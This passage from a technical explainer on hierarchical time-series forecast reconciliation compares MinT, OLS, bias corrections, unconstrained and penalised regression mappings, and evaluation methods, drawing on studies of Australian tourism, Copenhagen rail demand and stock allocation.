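MinT(Shrink) was much more accurate one month ahead, while LAD with equal weights was better over the whole year. The paper suggests that simple weights may avoid errors in specifying the covariance matrix at longer horizons, where MinT relies on a matrix of one-month-ahead errors.

LAD with a shrunk matrix more than doubled the errors for Australia, probably because W^(−1/2) mixes the series when W contains covariances. Each zᵢ then combines many adjustments, so an absolute loss on the zᵢ no longer isolates one bad forecast.

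Diagonal weights cause a different problem. LAD with variance or structural scaling gave nearly identical results to bottom-up forecasting throughout the tourism tests. These weights penalize changes to aggregates less because aggregates usually have larger errors, so LAD makes the forecasts add up by adjusting only the aggregates. Huber's loss mostly stayed close to MinT with diagonal weights, but it was also much less accurate than MinT with the shrunk matrix over longer periods.

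### When the bias changes

A correction based on past errors assumes that the bias will persist. Suppose that the firm estimated its weights and corrections while T's forecast was 10 too high, and that the bias then changed:

| Current bias in T | 10 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10, then MinT | 23.6 | 49.6 | 127.6 | 439.6 |
| Subtract 10, then OLS | 24.7 | 41.3 | 91.3 | 291.3 |
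| MinT with raw errors | 33.1 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| Leave out T | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| MinT without correction | 127.6 | 49.6 | 23.6 | 127.6 |

If head office starts to correct its own bias, the firm's subtraction of 10 makes an unbiased forecast 10 too low. MinT with raw errors is far less sensitive to this change because it gives T's forecast very little weight. But it still gives that forecast very little weight after the bias has disappeared, and its total of 32.2 is then worse than the 28 of the unreconciled forecasts. Subtracting 10 remains the better choice only while the true bias is within about 3 units of 10.

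A firm can track a drifting bias by averaging only recent errors. If T's bias grows by 0.5 units a month, a 12-month average lags the current bias by 3.25 units, and correcting T with it gives a total mean squared error of 35.5 after MinT. A four-month average is noisier but lags by only 1.25 units, which lowers the total to 28.1.

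## Reconciling without the unbiasedness constraint

No mapping that satisfies SGS = S can remove a bias that adds up across the hierarchy. Suppose sales average 100 for T, 60 for A and 40 for B, but the forecasts are 10 per cent too high and average 110, 66 and 44. Dividing the regional forecasts by 1.1 and summing them would remove the bias from all three forecasts, but this mapping violates the constraint because it changes forecasts that already add up.

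The errors of any mapping split into two parts:

```
y − SGŷ = (S − SGS)b + SG(y − ŷ)
```

The first part is the distortion that the mapping would cause even if the base forecasts were perfect, and the constraint sets it to zero. The second is the error passed on from the base forecasts. In the example, the first part averages 9.1 for T, 5.5 for A and 3.6 for B, and the second averages the same amounts with the opposite sign, so they cancel. In *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, Ben Taieb and Koo (2019) argue that users often care more about low squared errors than about unbiasedness. They look for the best trade-off between bias and variance, without requiring either part to average zero.

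### A guarantee against the base forecasts

In 2015 van Erven and Cugliari dropped the assumption of unbiased forecasts and asked for a guarantee instead: reconciled forecasts should never do worse than the base forecasts, whatever the outcome. They treated reconciliation as a game. The forecaster chooses coherent forecasts ỹ, and an opponent then picks the outcome that makes them look worst against the base forecasts:

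```
minimise over coherent ỹ the largest value, over permitted y, of
loss(y, ỹ) − loss(y, ŷ)
```

The loss is a sum of squared errors, weighted by how much errors in each series matter. The solution is the permitted point closest to the base forecasts under those weights. By the same geometric argument as for OLS, the loss falls by at least the weighted sum of the squared adjustments.

Suppose that a squared error in T counts twice as much as one in A or B. T should then move half as far as each region, so closing the gap of 5 lowers T by 1 and raises A and B by 2 each. The reconciled forecasts are 104, 62 and 42, and the weighted loss falls by 2 × 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, regardless of the firm's actual sales.

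With equal weights, the method gives the same answer as OLS. It is then still a projection and satisfies the constraint SGS = S, but without MinT's unbiasedness assumption. If the forecaster limits the possible outcomes, the method is no longer a fixed mapping G. For example, if the firm is certain that sales in A will be within 1 unit of the forecast, A can rise only to 61. With equal weights, T and B then share the remaining gap, which gives 103, 61 and 42. The guarantee covers only outcomes within that limit. Wickramasuriya adds that the method generally has no formula and needs quadratic programming, which can be a problem for large hierarchies.

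Van Erven and Cugliari tested the method on French electricity demand, divided into 17 tariff groups. It had lower losses than OLS and bottom-up forecasting for all the realistic weights they tried. The limits that worked best were very narrow, set at the 10 per cent quantile of recent absolute errors. A group's demand would fall within such limits only about one day in ten, so the guarantee rarely applied. The limits mainly kept the forecasts close to bottom-up. Van Erven and Cugliari also chose the quantile on the same data they used for the comparison.

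### The mapping with the lowest squared error

Past outcomes can show which mapping works best. Ben Taieb and Koo fit the forecasting models on one part of the record, make forecasts for a later part, and choose the G that minimises the average squared error there. They call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If each row of B contains the actual bottom series for one period and each row of Ŷ contains all the base forecasts, the solution is

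```
G = BᵀŶ(ŶᵀŶ)⁻¹
```

This is an ordinary regression of each bottom-level series on all the base forecasts, and it also solves the worst-case problem of Aikawa and colleagues.

Wickramasuriya studied the same solution with long-run averages in place of sample averages, under the name MinT-U, for "unconstrained":

```
G* = E[bŷᵀ] E[ŷŷᵀ]⁻¹
```

Its mean squared error cannot exceed MinT's, either in total or for any single series. A regression leaves errors r = b − G\*ŷ whose products with the base forecasts average zero. The errors of any other mapping G are r + (G\* − G)ŷ, so the cross terms vanish and

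```
E[(b − Gŷ)(b − Gŷ)ᵀ] = E[rrᵀ] + (G* − G) E[ŷŷᵀ] (G* − G)ᵀ
```

The last term has no negative diagonal entries, even after aggregation with S. MinT's mapping is one possible choice of G, so it cannot do better than G\*.

The size of the gain depends on how the series behave. In the sales example, suppose that the ideal forecasts average 60 for A and 40 for B, and vary from month to month with variances of 54 and 24. The three forecasters deviate from them as before, with unrelated deviations that have variances of 2, 6 and 2. The forecasts therefore satisfy even the strong version of MinT's assumption. The table compares two cases, measuring all forecasts from their long-run averages:

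| | Ideal regional forecasts vary independently | A's expected share is always 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down, total mean squared error | 55.6 | 21.0 |
| MinT | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Best unconstrained mapping | 23.3 | 20.4 |
| This month's unconstrained forecasts | 103.92, 62.92, 41.00 | 103.87, 62.32, 41.55 |

When the regions vary independently, dropping the constraint gains almost nothing. The unconstrained mapping only pulls the forecasts slightly towards their averages, because every unusual forecast is partly forecasting noise. When the regions' shares of the total are fixed, the mapping estimates them from the data and uses them as top-down forecasting does, but it also uses the regional forecasts.

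These figures apply when the long-run averages are known exactly. In practice, the regression estimates three coefficients for each region, while MinT(Sample) estimates one. If the monthly data are normal and independent, the formula used earlier for MinT(Sample) gives an expected error of (N − 1)/(N − 4) times the minimum with three coefficients and (N − 1)/(N − 2) times the minimum with one. The unconstrained regression has a lower expected error than MinT(Sample) after 17 months when the shares are fixed, but only after about 155 months, or 13 years, when the regions vary independently.

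Ben Taieb and Koo show that ERM and MinT converge to the same mapping as the record grows if the base forecasts are unbiased and the reconciled forecasts are constrained to be unbiased too. Unbiased base forecasts alone are not enough, because the base forecasts in both columns of the example satisfy MinT's assumption, yet the best mapping differs from MinT's.

The regression can also become harder as the base forecasts improve. If the forecast for T always equals the sum of the forecasts for A and B, the regression cannot distinguish a weight on T from the same weight on both A and B. ŶᵀŶ then has no inverse, and many mappings fit equally well. Ben Taieb and Koo, who use a generalised inverse to pick one solution, point out that well-specified models approach this situation as their estimates improve, because ideal forecasts add up.

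### Penalising the mapping

In a hierarchy with m series, of which n are bottom series, ERM estimates mn coefficients. Ben Taieb and Koo therefore add a lasso penalty on the entries of G, which sets many of them to zero. This pulls the forecasts towards zero, which is undesirable for series that are always positive. A second version penalises differences from the bottom-up mapping instead, so a strong penalty gives the bottom-up forecasts.

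They compared the methods on simulated data, on road occupancy in the San Francisco area and on visits to Wikipedia pages. The base forecasts came from ARIMA models, which forecast from past values and past errors, and from exponential smoothing (ETS). Each figure averages 100 hierarchies and shows the change in the one-step mean squared error over all series, relative to the base forecasts:

| Data (number of series) | Base forecasts | MinT(Shrink) | ERM, no penalty | ERM, pulled towards bottom-up |
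|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (7) | ARIMA | −0.4% | +2.3% | −0.1% |
| Simulated (7) | ETS | −0.1% | −5.5% | −6.6% |
| Simulated (126) | ARIMA | −1.6% | +66.9% | −1.4% |
| Simulated (126) | ETS | −0.4% | +80.3% | −4.3% |
| Road traffic (207) | ARIMA | −5.2% | not reported | −9.4% |
| Road traffic (207) | ETS | −10.5% | not reported | −0.8% |
| Wikipedia (199) | ARIMA | −2.4% | not reported | −1.9% |
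| Wikipedia (199) | ETS | −1.7% | not reported | −1.4% |

The simulated data came from ARIMA processes, so the ETS models were misspecified. Dropping the unbiasedness constraint helped with these models because the regression could correct their systematic errors, but it did not help when the models were correctly specified. On the real data, the penalised method was clearly better in one case, clearly worse in another and slightly worse on Wikipedia. Ben Taieb and Koo omitted the unpenalised results for the real data from their tables because those results were very poor.

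### Regressing every series on all the forecasts

Nguyen and colleagues aim to combine the information in all the base forecasts, and coherence is a by-product. Their information combination method, IComb, regresses every series in the hierarchy, including the aggregates, on all the base forecasts. Without a penalty, it gives the same forecasts as Wickramasuriya's sample version of MinT-U.

The forecasts from these separate regressions add up, even though no constraint requires it. If X contains the past base forecasts, the coefficients for one series y are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The matrix in front of y is the same for every series. Since past sales in T equal past sales in A plus those in B, the coefficients for T equal those for A plus those for B. The new forecast for T therefore equals the sum of the new forecasts for A and B.

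A ridge penalty ν, which penalises squared coefficients, changes the matrix to (XᵀX + νΛ)⁻¹Xᵀ, where Λ is diagonal and sets the relative penalty on each predictor. The argument still works as long as every regression uses the same predictors and the same penalty. Suppose that there is a single predictor, measured from its average, with a sum of squares of 100. Its products with past sales sum to 60 for A and 30 for B, and therefore to 90 for T:

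| Method | A | B | A + B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ridge, penalty of 20 for all | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ridge, penalty of 20 for A and B only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Lasso, each series separately | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Multivariate lasso | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Choosing the best penalty for each series separately would therefore destroy coherence. The ordinary lasso also destroys it, even with one penalty for all series, because it subtracts the same fixed amount from each coefficient, so the total subtracted for the two regions is twice that for T. The multivariate lasso penalises the length of each predictor's whole row of coefficients. It either drops a base forecast from all the regressions or shrinks its coefficients by the same proportion in every regression, which preserves the sums. Nguyen and colleagues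 prove this for any number of predictors.

The aggregates are much larger than the bottom series, so a forecaster may want to rescale the series before the regression. Rescaled sales no longer add up, but they satisfy another set of linear constraints, and the forecasts add up again once converted back to the original units. An intercept doesn't affect coherence either, because the historical averages also add up. For series that keep growing, the forecaster can shrink the forecasts towards a random walk with drift, which extends the latest value by the average past change.

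IComb only requires the predictors to be the same for every series, so the forecaster can remove some base forecasts or add outside ones, such as a consultant's second forecast for T. It can also improve forecasts that already add up, which MinT never changes, and it needs only standard regression software. The selection methods of Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya, including their variant without the constraint, estimate a sparse G, and Nguyen and colleagues note that these methods relied on a commercial solver.

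### What the extra freedom adds in a small example

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on their artificial hierarchy with a hidden factor, again without estimation error. The figures are mean squared errors summed over the three series, for 10,000 forecasts:

| Method | Each forecast uses only its own series' past | One forecaster knows the next value of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
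| OLS | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| IComb | 8.484 | 3.952 |

In the first version, the difference between the two parts is pure noise and has nothing to do with the factor. The total's past therefore contains everything that the record reveals about the future, and its own forecast is already ideal. MinT leaves that forecast alone and gives each part half of the gap. For the first part, this works out as

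```
half the total's forecast + half the difference between the parts' forecasts
```

The second term is noise, but MinT must keep it to satisfy the constraint. IComb drops it and divides the total's forecast equally, which is top-down forecasting. A direct calculation gives an expected error of 8.49 for this rule and 8.57 for MinT, in line with the simulations.

In general, IComb does not do as well as forecasts based on the full history of all series, as Nguyen and colleagues write. In this example, however, equal division gives exactly those full-history forecasts. The total benefit is only 1.3 per cent of the base forecasts' error.

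In the second version, the informed forecast should determine all the others. IComb puts all the weight on it and reaches the theoretical minimum of 4, apart from simulation error. MinT achieves most of this improvement while keeping the unbiasedness constraint, and IComb's error is 9 per cent lower than MinT's. The case for dropping the constraint is therefore weaker here than the comparison with the base forecasts suggests.

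### How long a record the regression needs

Wickramasuriya's simulations show what happens when the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients. The larger design has 43 series: a total, six groups and 36 bottom series. The bottom series follow a vector autoregression, in which a series can depend on the past of other series, while the base forecasts use only each series' own past. There is thus information for a regression to recover. In one variant, all the correlations between the bottom series' shocks are non-negative, and in the other some are negative. Each simulation held back the last observation and forecast it, and the table shows the change in mean squared error over 1,000 repetitions:

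| Correlations | Observations | OLS | MinT(Sample) | MinT(Shrink) | Unconstrained regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 101 | −4.3% | −15.1% | −17.3% | +9.2% |
| Non-negative | 301 | −3.7% | −19.5% | −19.3% | −25.3% |
| Non-negative | 501 | −3.7% | −23.5% | −23.0% | −31.0% |
| Mixed | 101 | −6.4% | −34.3% | −35.0% | −36.7% |
| Mixed | 301 | −6.2% | −36.4% | −36.0% | −58.0% |
| Mixed | 501 | −5.8% | −37.9% | −37.7% | −61.0% |

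With 101 observations and non-negative correlations, the unconstrained regression did about as well as MinT(Shrink) for the bottom series, reducing their error by 11.1 per cent. But it raised the error of the six groups by 32.3 per cent and that of the total by 4.1 per cent. This is probably because every regression uses the same predictors, so errors in their coefficients are correlated in the same way as the errors of the series. The coefficient errors accumulate in the sums when these correlations are positive and partly cancel when they are mixed.

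The data also had to be stationary, with averages, variances and correlations that stay the same over time. A series of 301 monthly observations covers 25 years, and few firms could assume that their sales patterns had been stable for that long.

Wickramasuriya's tests on real data gave less clear results. They used the number of nights Australians spent away from home each month from 1998 to 2019, starting with 120 months of data and forecasting one month ahead. To make the series roughly stationary, Wickramasuriya removed the seasonal pattern and, where necessary, replaced all the series in a hierarchy with their changes, which still add up across the hierarchy.

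For a total divided by four purposes of travel, the unconstrained regression reduced the error by 6.4 per cent, against 3.0 per cent for MinT(Shrink). But bottom-up forecasting reduced it by almost as much, 6.0 per cent. For a total divided into seven states, the regression raised the error by 5.9 per cent, while MinT(Shrink) reduced it by 0.9 per cent. Even this hierarchy of eight series requires 56 coefficients without the constraint, compared with seven for MinT. Wickramasuriya also suspects that the mostly positive correlations between the states' errors contributed to the regression's poor result.

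### The tourism test with 112 series

Nguyen and colleagues tested penalised regressions on a larger hierarchy from the same survey, with one national total, 7 states, 27 zones and 77 regions. They started with 120 months of data, forecast one to twelve months ahead, and moved forward one month at a time until November 2019. They tried 200 penalty values and kept the one with the lowest squared error in the last 40 months of the training data. They estimated the coefficients from one-month-ahead forecasts.

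The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, averaged over all twelve horizons. The ridge columns show the version without rescaling:

| Base forecasts and level | OLS | MinT(Shrink) | No penalty | Ridge with intercept | Ridge without intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA: Australia | +0.7% | +16.1% | +300% | −6.3% | −7.9% |
| ARIMA: states | −4.5% | +0.4% | +360% | −11.5% | −12.8% |
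| ARIMA: zones | −6.8% | −7.2% | +380% | −15.1% | −16.5% |
| ARIMA: regions | −4.8% | −5.7% | +411% | −14.1% | −15.7% |
| ARIMA: all series | −2.4% | +6.0% | +341% | −9.9% | −11.4% |
| ETS: Australia | −0.4% | +10.4% | +2,403% | −7.0% | −7.8% |
| ETS: states | −0.2% | +2.3% | +2,809% | −6.6% | −7.2% |
| ETS: zones | −3.5% | −3.2% | +3,364% | −7.5% | −9.1% |
| ETS: regions | −2.9% | −3.2% | +3,516% | −7.1% | −9.0% |
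| ETS: all series | −1.1% | +4.8% | +2,778% | −7.0% | −8.0% |

The regression overfitted badly without a penalty, but with a ridge penalty it beat both OLS and MinT(Shrink) at every level and for both types of base forecasts. For ARIMA forecasts of the national total, the version with an intercept gave its largest improvement, 10.3 per cent, at eight months ahead.

MinT(Shrink) looks worse in the overall rows than it was for most series. The average weights each series' squared error equally, and the national total's errors are so large that this one series accounts for nearly half of the ARIMA average. MinT(Shrink) made the forecasts more accurate for the zones and regions, which make up the great majority of the series (104). The unbiasedness constraint alone doesn't explain its overall result, because OLS satisfies the same constraint and reduced the average error. The ridge version with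 an intercept beat OLS, the better of the two constrained methods, by about 7.5 percentage points with ARIMA forecasts and 6 with ETS.

Part of ridge regression's gain with ARIMA came from correcting weak base forecasts. Switching from ARIMA to ETS base forecasts would have lowered the mean squared error by about 5.5 per cent, roughly half the reduction that ridge regression achieved. But ridge regression improved the ETS forecasts too, and that combination gave the best results in the test.

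Nguyen and colleagues tried twelve versions, combining a ridge or lasso penalty with three choices of scaling, each with or without an intercept. With ARIMA forecasts, the reduction ranged from 1.0 to 11.4 per cent, and two lasso versions did worse than OLS. With ETS forecasts, it ranged from 4.6 to 8.0 per cent, and all twelve beat OLS. Picking the best version after seeing the test results exaggerates the improvement a forecaster could expect, although the same version had the lowest overall error with both types of base forecasts.

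That version has no intercept, so correcting constant biases is unlikely to be the main source of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues believe that each base forecast contains a little information about many other series. Ridge regression keeps all these weak signals. The lasso keeps only some of the forecasts in a similar group, such as those for neighbouring regions that tourists visit on the same trip, and it tends to drop the wrong ones. With ETS forecasts, however, some lasso versions were best for the national total. One of them, which rescaled all the series and included an intercept, typically kept 40 to 60 of the 112 base forecasts.

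### The case for keeping the constraint

Panagiotelis and colleagues defend projections, but Wickramasuriya answers that the unconstrained mapping can still be more accurate on average. Both sides are right, and the choice depends on whether the forecaster can estimate this more accurate mapping and expects its advantage to last.

A projection does not change forecasts that already add up, so it preserves any information in them that is absent from the past data. Suppose that the firm will close region B next month and all three forecasters know it, so they forecast 60 for T, 60 for A and 0 for B. MinT and OLS return these numbers. The unconstrained mapping from the fixed-share example was fitted to data in which B always contributed 40 per cent of sales, and it returns 56.7, 34.0 and 22.7. It wrongly predicts sales in the closed region and cuts the forecast for A, which will stay open. A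 penalty towards bottom-up would reduce this error, while a penalty towards historical averages could make it worse.

The constraint also reduces the number of coefficients to estimate. For each bottom series, MinT estimates one coefficient per aggregate, while the unconstrained regression estimates one per series in the hierarchy. In the large tourism hierarchy, that means 35 coefficients instead of 112 for each of the 77 regions, or 2,695 instead of 8,624 in total. The reduction is greatest when there are few aggregates and many bottom series, as in most hierarchies.

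Ben Taieb and Koo describe another form of protection built into MinT. If the errors of the aggregates and those of the bottom series are uncorrelated, with covariance matrices W_a and W_b, MinT chooses the bottom forecasts β that minimise

```
(â − Cβ)ᵀ W_a⁻¹ (â − Cβ) + (β − b̂)ᵀ W_b⁻¹ (β − b̂)
```

where â and b̂ are the base forecasts of the aggregates and the bottom series. The first term asks the sums to match the forecasts of the aggregates. The second works like a ridge penalty that pulls each bottom forecast towards its base forecast, and pulls harder when that forecast has been reliable. This is sensible if the base forecasts are sound. If they are systematically wrong, the penalty pulls towards the wrong values, and Ben Taieb and Koo consider an explicit penalty on a freely estimated mapping safer.

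A reconciliation mapping can be learned from data while keeping the unbiasedness constraint. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* learns the best oblique projection from past data, so unbiased base forecasts stay unbiased. Such a projection can improve on MinT when W is poorly estimated, but it cannot account for A's fixed share or correct forecasts that are all 10 per cent too high.

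## Measuring whether reconciliation improved the forecasts

Reconciled forecasts add up whether or not they are accurate. To find out whether MinT helped, a firm has to compare the errors of the base and reconciled forecasts over many months, because MinT can increase the error in a single month even when W, the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, is correct.

### Repeating the forecasts at past dates

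The usual test extends the rolling procedure from the bias checks to the whole forecasting job, including reconciliation. At each of a series of past dates, called forecast origins, the forecaster uses only the information available at that date and takes four steps:

1. Fit the base forecasting models and forecast every series at each horizon of interest.
2. Estimate W from the errors made so far.
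3. Reconcile the forecasts with MinT and with the methods it has to beat.
4. Compare all the forecasts with the later outcomes and store the errors.

Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, ran a rolling-origin test on quarterly tourist trips in Australia, with 85 series and 28 forecast origins. At each origin, they refitted an exponential smoothing model to every series and re-estimated the shrunk error covariance matrix, W. Estimating W once from the whole record would give MinT information about the errors it is supposed to reduce.

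Three comparisons answer different questions:

| MinT compared with | Question |
|---|---|
| Base forecasts | Did reconciliation help at all? |
| Bottom-up | Did the forecasts of the aggregates add anything? |
| OLS | Was it worth estimating W? |

### Levels, horizons and scales

A single average can hide that reconciliation improved the forecasts at some levels and horizons and worsened them at others, so the forecaster should report each level and horizon separately. Squared errors also give most weight to the largest series, such as the national total in the 2026 tourism test.

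Scaled errors avoid this. The forecaster divides each series' errors by the average error of a seasonal naïve forecast on the training data. The naïve forecast repeats the value from a year earlier. If its average error is 10 units for T and 4 for B, an error of 5 counts as 0.5 for T and 1.25 for B. Nixtla's documentation reports the unscaled RMSE and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for each level.

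Percentage errors also remove the scale, but they work badly when many outcomes are zero. *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many passengers travel between each pair of stations in 20 minutes, and about 70 per cent of these counts are zero. One of its measures divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. When the outcome is zero, forecasts of 0.01 and 10 both score 200 per cent, so the zeros contribute about 140 points to the model's average of 163 per cent. A simple historical average scored only 92 per cent on this measure, although its mean squared error was 40 per cent higher than the model's on a slightly smaller set of observations.

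Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes (2023), in *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts*, discuss scale, zeros, horizons and the need for several test periods. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) replies that many of their points apply to any collection of dissimilar series, hierarchical or not.

### Testing the difference

The Diebold–Mariano test assesses whether one method is more accurate than another. The forecaster calculates the difference between their losses at each origin and divides the average difference by its standard error. Forecasts several months ahead overlap, so the standard error has to allow for correlation between origins, as in the bias checks.

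A real improvement can take years to detect. In the sales example, MinT with the true W lowers the total squared error of the base forecasts by an average of 4.4 a month, but the monthly difference has a standard deviation of 9.6. If the errors are normal and independent, the firm needs about 37 months of data to detect the improvement with 80 per cent probability. MinT's advantage over OLS averages only 1.1 a month, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and would take about 390 months, or 32 years, to detect.

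A larger hierarchy gives more evidence per month, but less than the number of series suggests, because errors are correlated across series. The rail test contains 376,464 forecasts for station pairs, but they come from 2,852 time intervals on about 52 weekdays.

Hu and Kang instead use a block bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws runs of four consecutive quarters and recalculates the average difference. For many hierarchies, the multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) test ranks the methods within each hierarchy, then checks which methods' average ranks differ from the best average rank by more than chance would explain.

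### The 2019 tourism application

The original evidence for MinT on real data comes from Wickramasuriya and colleagues (2019), who applied it to 228 months of the 555 Australian tourism series described earlier. They reported that MinT worked well both on these data and in simulations. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2026), shrinkage estimators of W typically performed best.

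Because the data have more series than months, the application is evidence for MinT(Shrink) and not for an unrestricted estimate of W.

In the two later tourism tests described in earlier sections, MinT(Shrink) made forecasts of the national total less accurate on average over horizons of one to twelve months.

### Rail demand under disruption

The rail test has far more data for estimating W. Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues used 2017 ticket records for 12 stations on the Copenhagen S-train network. The bottom series are the 132 flows from one station to another, and the 24 aggregates are the departures from and arrivals at each station. Each flow belongs to one departure total and one arrival total, so the structure is grouped. Separate neural networks forecast the flows and the station totals.

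They estimated W from training data only and compared the methods one interval ahead. The table shows changes in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts:

| Method | Flows | Station totals |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| WLS, variance scaling | −0.6% | −1.0% |
| MinT(Shrink) | −1.8% | −2.2% |
| MinT(Sample) | −2.3% | −2.7% |
| Neural reconciler | −2.0% | −2.2% |

The neural reconciler replaces G with a small network that turns all the base forecasts into new flows, which S then sums. MinT(Sample) probably did best because the training data contain about 10,000 intervals for only 24 aggregates. By the formula given earlier, estimation error then reduces accuracy by only about 0.2 per cent, so there is little reason to shrink the covariance estimate. The published comparison omits bottom-up, so it does not show how much of the improvement in the station totals came from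 using the forecasts made directly for those totals.

The ranking changed when trains ran late or did not run:

| Condition | MinT(Sample) | Neural reconciler | Flow forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancellations at the origin | −2.3% | −2.1% | 373,144 |
| Cancellations at the origin | −1.2% | −2.3% | 3,320 |
| Cancellations at the destination | −3.6% | −5.6% | 3,179 |
| Delays over 60 seconds at the origin | −4.3% | −5.2% | 3,208 |
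| Delays over 60 seconds at the destination | −5.0% | −6.1% | 3,074 |

Each disrupted group contains less than 1 per cent of the forecasts, and the results have no confidence intervals, so the neural reconciler's lead is only suggestive. The evidence that reconciliation still helps during disruptions is stronger, because both methods reduced the error in every group.

The gains were larger during disruptions because disruptions widened the gaps between the two networks' forecasts. In theory, the expected gain from MinT grows with the square of the gap, and in the sales example it is 0.44 times the squared gap. The average squared gap was about 74 per cent higher in intervals with cancellations than in undisrupted ones. Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues also sorted all the test intervals by the size of the gap. The neural reconciler reduced the mean squared error of the flows by 0.0019 in the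 third with the smallest gaps, 0.0091 in the middle third and 0.0371 in the third with the largest. In the upper two groups, the gain was about 2.5 per cent of the average squared gap.

At horizons of up to two hours, the neural reconciler lowered the flows' mean squared error by 3.7 to 4.1 per cent, compared with 2.4 to 2.7 per cent for MinT(Sample), even though MinT had a separate W for each horizon. The neural reconciler does not have to satisfy SGS = S, so it can correct biases that MinT cannot. In the one-step test, it reduced the average error of the station totals from 0.13 passengers to almost zero.

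To test how much better forecasts of the station totals could help, the researchers gave the neural reconciler the actual totals instead of forecasts. The mean squared error of the flow forecasts fell by 34 per cent. The actual totals aren't available in advance, but the result suggests that better forecasts of the aggregates would help more than a better reconciliation method.

### Focusing on one level

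Some users care mainly about one level, such as the regions where they place staff. Nugteren and colleagues argue that MinT lowers the overall error but may do so at the expense of some levels. They replace the two-step procedure with one Bayesian model:

```
posterior ∝ penalty on incoherence × likelihood of the data × shared prior
```

The shared prior pulls the parameters of related series towards each other, which helps series with noisy or incomplete data. The penalty treats the gap between the fitted values of two levels as a normal variable with mean zero and a standard deviation that the user chooses. With a standard deviation of 1 unit, nearly all the fitted gaps would be smaller than 3 units. The forecasts therefore almost add up, so a firm that needs exact sums still has to reconcile them. The user can also give one level more weight in the fitting.

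With unbiased forecasts and the true W, MinT improves every level, and giving one level extra weight does not change the mapping. A level that gets worse on average is therefore a sign of bias or a poor estimate of W. Weighting the levels can still help when fitting the forecasting models, because it changes their parameters, which MinT takes as given. This matters if no choice of parameters fits every level well, since the weights then affect which levels the models fit best.

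Nugteren and colleagues report better accuracy on simulated data and Australian tourism data. The shared prior could improve the forecasts by itself, so a fair test of the level weights would compare the same model with and without them, at each level.

### When bottom-up is already the best

In *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024) proved that MinT can reduce to bottom-up in a temporal hierarchy, such as quarterly sales and their annual total. They assumed that each quarterly value equals a fixed multiple of the previous one plus an unpredictable shock, and that the forecaster uses the correct model at both time scales.

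The quarterly forecasts then already use everything in the record, since anyone who knows the quarterly figures also knows the annual ones. The gap between the annual forecast and the sum of the quarterly forecasts consequently says nothing about the quarterly errors. In the MinT formula, every entry of WU for a quarterly series is zero:

```
cov(quarter's error, annual error) − sum of cov(quarter's error, each quarter's error) = 0
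```

MinT keeps the quarterly forecasts and replaces the annual forecast with their sum. With φ = 0.8 and a shock variance of 1, for example, this reduces the annual forecast's error variance from 23.1 to 18.9.

The result depends on a correct model for the bottom series. In simulations, bottom-up became much less accurate when the quarterly model left out some of the dependence on past values. Neubauer and Filzmoser also tested five collections of real series. The table shows the change in mean squared error in new data, as a trimmed average over the series:

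| Data | Series | Bottom-up | MinT(Sample) | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 23 | −2% | −2% | −2% |
| Food demand | 122 | +4% | +1% | −1% |
| M3 forecasting competition | 756 | −9% | −13% | −11% |
| Prison population | 8 | −40% | −30% | −14% |
| Tourism | 525 | +1% | −2% | −1% |

Bottom-up beat MinT(Sample) only for the prison data, which contain eight series. The MCB test showed practically no difference between the two on new data. Every test in a temporal hierarchy should therefore include bottom-up as a benchmark, but these results do not support using it by default.

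Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues had earlier found that temporal reconciliation helps most when the forecaster is unsure of the right model. The heat demand results from Aarhus are also evidence against relying on bottom-up aggregation, because reconciliation improved even the hourly forecasts, which bottom-up aggregation never changes.

### Do coherent forecasts lead to better decisions?

Different departments can plan from the same numbers once the forecasts add up. However, coherence alone does not make the resulting decisions good. Hu and Kang illustrate this with two stores that must share 85 units of stock. Expected demand is 40 units in store 1 and 60 in store 2, with variances of 400 and 100. Each missing unit costs 9 in store 1 and 1.5 in store 2, while each unsold unit costs 1 in either. All the allocations below add up to 85:

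| Method | Store 1 | Store 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the expected demands equally, as OLS does | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123.2 |
| Adjust them in proportion to their variances, as MinT does here | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144.3 |
| Split the stock equally | 42.5 | 42.5 | 96.9 |
| Minimise the expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91.1 |

MinT takes most of the missing 15 units from store 1 because demand there is the hardest to forecast. But uncertain demand and expensive shortages are reasons to send more stock to store 1, so it is a mistake to use a reconciled forecast of average demand as a stock allocation.

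Hu and Kang make a similar point with real tourism data. They used the same MinT(Shrink) forecasts to calculate two numbers for each of 76 regions, the expected number of trips and the level that trips should stay below with 80 per cent probability. The second is the right choice when a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus.

| Measure | Expected value | 80 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
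| Scaled squared error | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Scaled cost, with shortages four times as expensive | 2.61 | 1.67 |

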